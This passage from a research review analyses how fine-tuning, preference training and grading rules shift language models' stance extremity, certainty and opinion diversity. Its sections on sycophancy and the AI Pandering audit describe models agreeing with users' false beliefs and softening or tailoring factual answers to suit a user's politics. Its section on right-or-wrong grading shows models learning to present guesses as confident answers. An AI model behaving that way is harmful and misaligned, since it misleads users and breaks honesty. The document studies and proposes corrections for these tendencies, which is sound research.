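Bani-Harouni and colleagues also compared their method with the two earlier corrections on the trivia questions. PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and PPO-C 0.361, so neither was much better than Bani-Harouni and colleagues' own untrained model, at 0.346. Leng and colleagues measured their gains relative to ordinary preference training, so these results do not contradict them. The PPO-M and PPO-C models were also less accurate, at 57% and 53%, which suggests that the underlying models differed.

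The models in these experiments are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence persisted in several larger models from 2024 and 2025, but they did not examine which rewards had produced it. A proper scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against, so developers can use it for forecasts but not for questions such as whether the city should charge the fee.

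### Right-or-wrong grading

Many factual tasks have an answer key, so a grader can give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this rule, "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with even a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.05, so it beats abstaining.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on the other 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it averages a score of 70 and 30 wrong answers. If it states its guesses as plainly as the answers it knows, it will sound sure of all 100 answers even though, on average, 30 of them are wrong.

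Penalizing wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *c* points and abstaining scores zero, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the threshold is 50%, and the model above would score 60 by abstaining and 40 by guessing. Zhou and colleagues scored people the same way in a trivia game, where players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking it up.

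Right-or-wrong grading does not always worsen overconfidence. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are right, and it states 80% certainty in those and 70% in the wrong ones. By the covariance rule, average certainty initially rises at a rate of 0.025 and accuracy at 0.25, so the gap between them shrinks. The harm comes from questions the model would otherwise have declined to answer, and from tests that count only right answers.

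None of this is direct evidence about contested opinions. A grader with no answer key for the entry fee question cannot reward one side as correct. Training on factual questions could still teach a model the habit of committing to a single answer, and the model might carry this habit over to questions of value, but this hypothesis about generalisation would need its own test.

The situation changes if the developer uses public or expert opinion as the answer key. Suppose 55% of residents support the fee, and the grader checks each answer against the view of a randomly chosen resident. An answer supporting the fee scores 0.55 on average, and one opposing it scores 0.45. Strong optimisation then leads to preference collapse, even though the grader consults every resident equally often. If the developer instead asks the model what share of residents support the fee and applies a proper scoring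 rule, the best reply is 55%.

### Agreement with the user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance argument to agreement with a user's false belief. Their result is exact at any optimisation pressure, provided that training reaches the optimum. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over those answers and m₀ the average over the rest. Then

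change in the share that agrees = p(1 - p)(m₁ - m₀)/Z,

where Z = p × m₁ + (1 - p) × m₀. Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. As before, average rewards decide the result under light pressure, and the best-scoring answers can decide it under strong pressure. The factor p(1 - p) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so light pressure barely changes a model that almost never gives in.

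Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. The gap depends on the average log-odds of raters choosing the agreeing answer, not on how often they choose it. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time to nine out of ten correcting answers, but only 1% of the time to the tenth, which is exceptionally good. They then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are -0.09, so a reward model that fits these preferences will on average score agreement slightly lower.

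This bias also differs from a political lean because raters may reward an answer for agreeing with the user, whether the user supports or opposes the fee. Collecting data from both sides would not remove the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it may be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

One study tested whether reward models favour agreeing with users by adding a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge to the model's first answer, to factual questions. The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them all with public reward models. The average reward was higher for correcting answers on most prompts, but higher for agreeing answers on roughly 30 to 40% of them.

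They then drew several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, agreement rose on the prompts where it earned a higher reward and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. These tests do not show how common the bias is on contested opinions. Raters have a reason to reject a flattering answer that gets a fact wrong, but they may have no such reason on a matter of opinion like the entry fee.

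Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of each answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

λ = ln(m₁/m₀)/β

when m₁ is larger than m₀, and zero otherwise. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim about traffic 30% of the time, agreeing answers earn 1.0 and correcting ones earn 0.6. At β = 5, agreement rises to 76%. A penalty of 0.4 cancels the difference and keeps it at 30%. Among all the trained models that satisfy this limit, the corrected one is closest, in KL divergence, to the model that training would otherwise have produced.

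Shapira and colleagues derive this penalty but do not train a model with it. The penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when an answer endorses the user's view only through selective emphasis. It also only stops agreement from increasing, so a model that was already too agreeable stays that way. When the user expresses an opinion, there is no false belief to show which answers to penalise, so a developer would have to decide how much agreement is acceptable.

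### How agreement changes the three properties

In the earlier example, the model's answers take the five stances from -2 to +2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Five users each hold one of these stances, and an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the user's stance and 0 otherwise. The table shows the optimum at β = 2.

| Answers to | Stance extremity | Stance entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
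| Any user, before training | 0.80 | 1.47 |
| A user at -2 or +2 | 1.27 | 1.39 |
| A user at -1 or +1 | 0.91 | 1.07 |
| A neutral user | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| All five users together | 0.92 | 1.54 |

Users at the ends of the scale get more extreme answers, and the neutral user gets milder ones. Each user sees less variety, but a researcher who pooled all the answers would find slightly more, because different users now get different answers. A researcher whose prompts never mentioned the user's opinion might see no change.

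Raters may also notice only which side an answer takes. If every answer on the user's side earns the same reward, a user at +1 gets answers with an extremity of 1.15 instead of 0.91, because strong support earns as much as mild support. The answers would then be more extreme than the user even if raters had no preference for extreme answers.

The fall in variety also depends on how strong the pressure is. For a user at +2, whose stance is rare at the start, entropy rises to 1.52 nats at β ≈ 0.9, then falls. Moderate sycophancy towards someone with an unusual opinion can therefore make a model's answers to that person more varied.

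### An audit with politically distinct users

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) and Grok with simulated users. DeepSeek-V3.2 played these users as five political characters, from the extreme left to the extreme right, each in three conversational tones. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines and tried to win the chatbot over. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded or never would, or when the conversation reached a length limit. The researchers ran every combination of character and tone 100 times.

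*AI Pandering*, which had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in March 2026, reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90% of conversations, most strongly with the extreme characters. That fits the first prediction, but it does not establish that extreme users received extreme answers, because the simulated users judged agreement themselves and some of their claims are easy to accept. For example, the far-right character argues that people have a right to question official medical claims, which a chatbot can accept while fully supporting vaccination.

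The second measure, the similarity between the user's text and the chatbot's, also doesn't score stance. It rose by an average of only 0.0016 per turn, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. In the researchers' own check, GPT-4o could not reliably tell the far-right character's opening statements from the mainstream conservative's. Scoring the chatbots' replies for stance, from -2 to +2, would be a better test.

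After each conversation, the researchers asked factual questions in the same session, including whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to the extreme conservative in about 60 to 70% of cases, compared with over 85% for the centrist and liberal characters. Grok did so in about 75% of cases for liberals and 65% for extreme conservatives. The other answers typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence.

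This looks more like a change in certainty than in stance, because the chatbots still mostly rejected the claim, but in softer terms. Unhedged wording is generally rewarded, but here hedging pleases the user. Both pressures can exist in the same model, so the average number of hedges across all users could stay the same while conservatives see more of them and liberals see fewer.

The same figures do not support the prediction that every user gets less varied answers. The entropy of whether ChatGPT's answer contained an explicit "no" was between 0.88 and 0.97 bits for the extreme conservative character and below 0.61 bits for the centrist and liberal characters. The character who disagreed with the chatbot's default got more varied wording, as the calculation for moderate pressure suggests.

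The evidence better supports the prediction of greater differences across users. Both chatbots recommended different news sources to different characters, although Grok recommended conservative sources more widely than ChatGPT did. Grok made 98% of its recommendations of books by the left-wing author Naomi Klein to the extreme-left character. But the chatbots tailored some answers little or not at all. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, they almost always answered with an explicit "no", and ChatGPT's answers showed no political pattern. Its explanations of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either.

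Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit, because the simulated users express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. They also checked whether the simulated users drifted towards the chatbot, and found that in most conditions these users held their position in more than 85% of conversations. The audit cannot show that preference rewards caused the tailoring, because it compares users rather than stages of training. A model could also learn to adapt to its audience from example answers or from human conversations in its pretraining data.

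### Balance

Some developers want a model to set out both sides of a contested question instead of taking one. If graders reward this, neutral and two-sided answers become more common, so extremity falls. Stance entropy also falls unless such answers were rare at the start.

Lake and colleagues found this combination in Llama 2 Chat, but that does not prove that a reward for balance caused it, since instructions or example answers could have had the same effect.

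If graders scoring for balance give "it depends on your values" the same score as a careful account of both sides, training does not favor the careful account. Graders can avoid this problem by checking whether an answer gives the best arguments for each side.

Balance can also mean treating opposite requests alike. A grader could compare a speech for the fee with a speech against it and reward the model when both are equally well argued. Each speech could still take the strongest possible stance, so this reward would reduce bias between users without making the speeches less extreme. A developer who reports training for "even-handedness" should specify which kind of balance the graders rewarded.

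Rewards for balance and for agreement can conflict. Suppose the five-stance model earns 1 for a neutral answer and also 1 for matching a user at +2. At β = 2, 70% of its answers to that user are neutral and 18% are at +2. The two rewards are equal, but extremity falls to 0.50 because neutral answers were four times as common as +2 answers at the start. With a different starting model, answers that match the user could become more common than neutral ones.

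A reward that scores each answer separately cannot directly reward variety, because the score doesn't depend on the other answers. Giving every reasonable stance the same reward only preserves the starting model's mix of stances. To match the mix of opinions in a survey, a developer would have to score answers as a group or adjust the rewards to offset the starting model's tendencies.

### Whether raters favour extreme stances

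None of the studies discussed here shows that human raters or reward models favour extreme stances as such. The closest study is *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025), which examined seven openly available reward models. Elle had each model score every answer option to 493 opinion survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Groups with more extreme political ideologies were among those the reward models matched less well.

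A reward model with no preference between stances could also produce this result, even though the result seems to count against a preference for extremes. Such a model would give each of five options 20%. Suppose a moderate group's answers are split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%, and a more extreme group's 0%, 0%, 10%, 30% and 60%. On Elle's scale, where 1 is a perfect match, the indifferent model scores 0.90 with the moderate group and 0.63 with the extreme one. The comparison measures how closely two distributions match, not whether a stronger answer earns more reward than a milder one on the same side.

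A direct test of whether reward increases with distance from neutral would use pairs of answers that differ in position but not in tone, length or quality. The four sentences about a small rush-hour fee and a £50 daily charge are a simple example. A researcher could have a reward model score all four as replies to the same question, then compare the strong position with the mild one separately for tentative and certain wording. The researcher would repeat this for many issues, with strong positions on both sides. Human raters could judge the same pairs.

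Rewarding unhedged wording can make a model's positions more extreme if it hedges its extreme positions least. Studies therefore need to compare extreme and moderate answers that express equal certainty before attributing a higher reward to the stance.

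## Finding the training stage responsible

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant shows how much changed, but not which training stage caused each change. Suppose an assistant's answers about the entry fee are more uniform and more certain than its base model's. Supervised fine-tuning may have caused the uniformity and preference training the certainty, in which case the developer would need two remedies. Measuring the model after each stage can separate the two effects.

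### The checkpoint procedure

The researcher takes the base model and a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) from the end of each stage, then asks each one the same questions, with the same wording, number of repetitions and temperature. One scorer rates all the answers without knowing which checkpoint produced them. The researcher uses answers about contested propositions to measure stance extremity, average lean and stance entropy, and a separate question to measure certainty. Factual questions with known answers are used to check whether a rise in certainty is also a rise in overconfidence.

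The researcher then compares each checkpoint with the one its training started from, and checks the changes against those each mechanism should cause. For example, a reward for unhedged wording should raise certainty but barely change entropy. Supervised fine-tuning should move all three properties towards those of its example answers, so it helps to score a sample of those answers in the same way.

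Some conditions are hard to hold fixed across checkpoints. Lake and colleagues found that a base model behaves more like a chat model when the prompt includes a few example answers. Testing the base model with and without such examples shows how much of a difference between checkpoints comes from the prompt. Developers also recommend different temperatures for different checkpoints, so the comparison is worth repeating at the recommended settings.

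Even a close match only suggests a cause, because a new stage usually changes both the data and the training method. Confirming the cause requires retraining the stage with only one thing changed, for example on the same preference pairs with the hedges removed from both answers.

### Diversity across the stages of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras applied this procedure to diversity alone. They used 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, from Olmo 3, a family of models with published training data. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summarising news to discussing contested topics.

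Three training routes start from the same base model. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and then reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. If the starting model gives answer *a* probability p₀(a) and the trained model gives it p(a), the change implies a reward gap between *a* and another answer *b* of

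r(a) - r(b) = (1/β) × [ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) - ln(p(b)/p₀(b))].

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gap predicts how often raters prefer *a* to *b*, and DPO adjusts the trained model until the predictions fit the raters' choices. In theory, DPO has the same optimum as training on a reward model with a KL penalty, so the same predictions apply.

The study's main measure of diversity is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of the answers to a prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The figures for contested topics come from the published distances for PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models.

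| Line and prompts | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | -62% | -4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | -38% | -23% | -5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | skipped | skipped | -7% | 93% |
| Think, contested topics | -75% | -3% | 0% | 22% |
| Instruct, contested topics | -65% | -11% | -1% | 22% |
| RL-Zero, contested topics | skipped | skipped | -5% | 95% |

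Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early drop in the Think line to its example answers, which all came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's examples came from more sources, but its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. This stage therefore raised diversity by 24 points, and the 38% in the table is what remained of the earlier loss.

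DPO then removed more diversity from Instruct, which still had more of it. The paper's explanation is that DPO makes only small adjustments when the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model would generate anyway. But the two lines used different preference pairs, which may also have contributed.

On contested topics, both Olmo lines had lost most of their diversity by the end of supervised fine-tuning, before Olmo's own training used any preference comparisons or rewards. Preference collapse and typicality bias can therefore directly explain only the smaller, later losses. They may still have contributed indirectly to Think's earlier loss by narrowing the answers of the two models it learned to imitate.

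The 93% for RL-Zero does not show that rewards are harmless to diversity, because these models also changed less in other ways. They solved between 50% and 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Rewards for correct maths or working code are also unlikely to change how a model discusses politics, whereas training on human preferences might.

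Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, less than 10% of the fall in diversity remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Contested topics have no answer key, so this method cannot show how much of the diversity lost on them was errors and how much was legitimate views.

### Similar answers that contradict one another

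Another measure in the study comes closer to measuring differences of opinion. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that they contradict each other. The score is 1 minus the average entailment probability plus the average contradiction probability, so a score above 1 means that contradiction is more probable than entailment on average. On the PRISM prompts, the base model scored 1.09, the finished Think model 1.04 and the finished Instruct model 0.95.

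Think's answers had therefore become much more similar in their embeddings, but they still contradicted one another slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues describe this as converged phrasing, although their measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.24 to 0.74 on the same prompts. They could not determine whether the contradictions reflected a real variety of positions or an incoherent model.

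A third possibility is that some contradictions may come from the order in which answers present their arguments. The classifier compares the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of the other, the second with the second, and so on. If one answer gives the case for the entry fee and then the case against, and another gives the same two cases in reverse order, their sentences could contradict each other throughout even though both answers are balanced. Sorting the answers into "for", "against" and "both" would test this.

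The researchers also checked whether Think's reasoning before it answers caused the uniformity. When they made the model skip this reasoning, the average distance on the PRISM prompts rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. The reasoning therefore explains little of the loss on contested topics. The researchers say that skipping it never restored diversity, but their figures for summaries of Reddit posts show a rise from 0.161 to 0.323. Those summaries also became worse.

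The study did not measure how extreme or how certain the answers were. Supervised fine-tuning could have moved them towards careful balance or towards strong agreement, and the embedding distances might look much the same in either case. Scoring the stored answers for stance and hedging would show which happened.

### Training towards one side

One-sided training is hard to study in released models because their developers pursue many aims at once. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately gave models one-sided training. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions that represent opposite poles of one of six cultural-value dimensions. For the uncertainty dimension, one question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. They trained one copy of a model towards each pole of each dimension,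 which makes twelve runs per model, and tested the copies on 1,536 questions kept out of training.

They measured default collapse as the share of questions on which the model favoured the trained pole when the prompt named no perspective. They measured steerability as the share on which it favoured each pole when instructed to.

For Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning raised the trained pole's share from an average of 50% to 100%. Steerability fell from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, and to 0.9% by the end. Those 48 updates covered about a tenth of the first pass through the training questions. The results were nearly the same for questions about work and family, two topics excluded from training.

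Steerability declined later in training when the models answered in their own words than when they took the multiple-choice test. A language model rated the written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full support for the requested pole. When the prompt asked for the pole that training had opposed, the average rating was 6.28 before training, 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. The final models could still argue for that pole to some extent, even though they almost never picked its option in the multiple-choice test.

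On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise which option matched the requested pole. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed models solely to recognise the matching option. Steerability recovered to 95%, but the default answer stayed on the trained pole for 90% of questions. This training therefore remedies lost steerability but does little to reverse default collapse. The recognition and steering prompts used similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery.

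Steerability can fall while recognition rises. In a smaller test with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% during one-sided training, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

### One-sided preferences at different pressures

Reward-based training had a similar effect on the default, and the effect depended on β. When all the preference labels favoured one pole, Llama 3.1 favoured it by default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20 and 92% at β = 1,000. When only 55% of the labels favoured it, the share at β = 1,000 was 70%. The reward models trained on those divided labels scored the majority pole's option higher on roughly two-thirds of the held-out questions. That 70% is therefore close to what the theory predicts for very strong pressure, where a model picks the higher-scoring option even if the gap is tiny.

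With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β, probably because all the training pairs favoured the same pole. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no finite reward gap fits a unanimous preference, so longer training can keep widening the gap whatever the value of β.

Under weak pressure (β = 10), the Llama models gave the two answer letters an average of only 13% of their probability, and their free-form answers were harder to steer than those of models trained at β = 1,000. The KL term may be responsible, because it covered only the balance between the two options and did not stop probability from moving to other text. With so little probability on the letters, the multiple-choice percentages for these runs are uncertain. Among the supervised fine-tuning runs, steerability was just as low in the six where the letters kept at least 80% of the probability.

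### Stronger positions or more answers on one side

When the prompt requested no perspective, the average free-form rating with supervised fine-tuning rose from 4.00 to 5.54 after 48 updates and to 6.09 by the end, where 7 now means full support for the trained pole. This rating measures average lean, but its rise could easily be mistaken for evidence that the models' positions became more extreme.

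Dierking and colleagues trained pairs of runs in opposite directions, reversed the scale for one run in each pair, and averaged the two scores. The untrained model therefore scores 4.00 whatever it writes, so this starting value doesn't measure how extreme its positions are.

The reported averages of 4.00 at the start of training, 5.54 after 48 updates and 6.09 at the end don't show whether the answers became more extreme. If every answer were 2.09 points from neutral throughout, and the share favouring the trained pole rose from 50% to 87% to 100%, the averages would be the same with no change in extremity. If all the answers had started at neutral, the same averages would mean a large increase. The final extremity must be at least 2.09 out of a possible 3, because the average distance from neutral cannot be smaller than the average lean, but the averages don't limit the starting extremity.

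When prompts requested the trained pole, the average rating of the answers rose from 6.28 to 6.59 during training. This is only weak evidence that positions became stronger, because the average could also rise if fewer answers ignored the instruction. Calculating the average distance of each rating from 4 would settle the question, and the team has already collected the necessary ratings.

The free-form test also used only one answer per question. It shows how one-sided a model is across many questions, but measuring stance entropy would require repeated answers to each question.

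### Setting a target for the mix of stances

Dierking and colleagues also propose a training method that limits default collapse. In stance-distribution matching, the developer specifies how often each stance should appear, and training maximises

average reward - (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model) - (1/η) × KL(stance shares ‖ target shares).

A smaller η makes departures from the target more costly. At the optimum, the share of each stance is proportional to

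(share under ordinary reward training)^(1 - α) × (target share)^α, where α = β/(β + η).

Suppose ordinary reward training would make 98% of a model's answers support the entry fee, and the target is 60%. With α = 0.5, the optimal model supports the fee in 90% of its answers. The experiments used β = 100 and η = 1, which gives α = 0.99 and would bring support down to 61%. The relative probabilities of answers that take the same stance are the same as under ordinary reward training, so the model still favours the better-rewarded arguments on each side.

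The practical version is looser than the theory. Estimating stance shares for every question would require many answers to each, so training compares the target with a judge model's ratings pooled across all relevant questions. A model could meet this pooled target by always supporting the entry fee and always opposing a parking charge, with zero stance entropy on each question. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target arguably more natural, because a model need not change its stance each time someone repeats a request. But people who ask only about the entry fee would never see the opposing stance.

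In two preliminary tests, the researchers rewarded one pole of one dimension and set a target for another. The model's default moved to the rewarded pole, and its stances on the other dimension moved closer to the target. The researchers leave open whether the method preserves steerability.

Both targets were weighted toward fairly strong positions. Neither assigned any answers to the neutral rating, and one put 25% of answers at each end of the scale. A model that matched that target would have an extremity of 2.34 out of 3. A developer who wants varied but moderate answers would need a target with more weight near the middle.

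### When fine-tuning restores diversity

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the loss of opinion diversity in Olmo 3, but it can also correct a model that is too uniform or too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two independent answers to a question take the same stance. If pₖ is the share of answers with stance *k*, this chance is C = Σ pₖ². The collision ratio R is the model's C divided by the target population's C. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

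Training on a small sample can cause either error. If 80% of residents support the entry fee, the residents' C is 0.68. Suppose that after training on small samples, half the models give answers supporting the fee 60% of the time and half do so 80% of the time. The models' average C is 0.60, so R averages 0.88 and their answers are too varied on average. If the two rates are instead 80% and 100%, R averages 1.24 and the answers are too uniform on average. Both errors shrink as the model learns the population's answers more accurately, because the gap in C cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the population to the model.

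The researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. On programming problems, where similarity depended on the structure of the code, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from above and below. The programming results show that a language model can be too varied, but they are weak evidence that one would express too wide a range of opinions.

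A model can have a ratio of 1 and still misrepresent the population. If 80% of residents support the fee and a model opposes it in 80% of its answers, both have a C of 0.68. Comparing their average leans would reveal the error.

These results are compatible with the losses in Olmo 3, because supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the diversity of its examples. The answers of two similar models are much less diverse than those of thousands of survey respondents. A researcher should therefore measure the stance entropy of the examples before attributing lost diversity to the training method.

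### Predictions for each mechanism

In the table, "derived" means that the prediction follows from the training objective if training reaches its optimum. "Observed" means that a study measured the change after such training, though the change may not have been caused by the training. "Untested" means that neither the derivations nor these studies settle the prediction.

| Mechanism | Stance extremity | Certainty | Opinion diversity |
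|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on narrow examples | Approaches that of the examples (derived) | Approaches that of the examples (derived) | Repeated answers become more alike (observed) |
| Supervised fine-tuning on a population's answers | Approaches the population's (derived) | Untested | Approaches the population's (observed) |
| Preference for one side | Depends on which stances earn the most (derived) | No direct effect (derived) | One side dominates across questions (observed) |
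| Preference for typical answers | Approaches that of the most common stance (derived) | Untested | Falls across repeated answers (derived) |
| Reward for unhedged wording | No direct effect (derived) | Rises (observed) | No direct effect (derived) |
| Right-or-wrong grading | Untested | Guesses replace "I don't know" (derived) | Falls on factual questions as errors disappear (derived) |
| Reward for agreeing with the user | Approaches the user's (derived) | Untested | Under strong pressure, falls for each user; can rise across users (derived) |
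| Stance-distribution matching | Approaches the target's (derived) | Untested | Pooled stances approach the target (observed) |

The table's predictions for extremity are all derived, so checkpoint studies that score individual answers for stance would be especially useful. The "no direct effect" cells also need testing, because hedging and stance may be linked in the starting model.

### A remedy for the wrong property

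Suppose 98 of 100 answers from an assistant support the entry fee, nearly always without a hedge. Its developer decides the problem is overconfidence and adds a reward for tentative wording. In the next version, most answers include "probably", but 98 of 100 still support the fee. The answers express less certainty, but stance entropy remains 0.14 bits and users still almost never see an objection to the fee.

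Testing checkpoints would have led the developer to a different remedy. If entropy fell during supervised fine-tuning, and nearly all the example answers about the fee supported it, the developer should add well-argued examples opposing the fee. If certainty rose only later, during preference training, the new examples might not change the assured tone, and the developer would then have to correct the preference data too.
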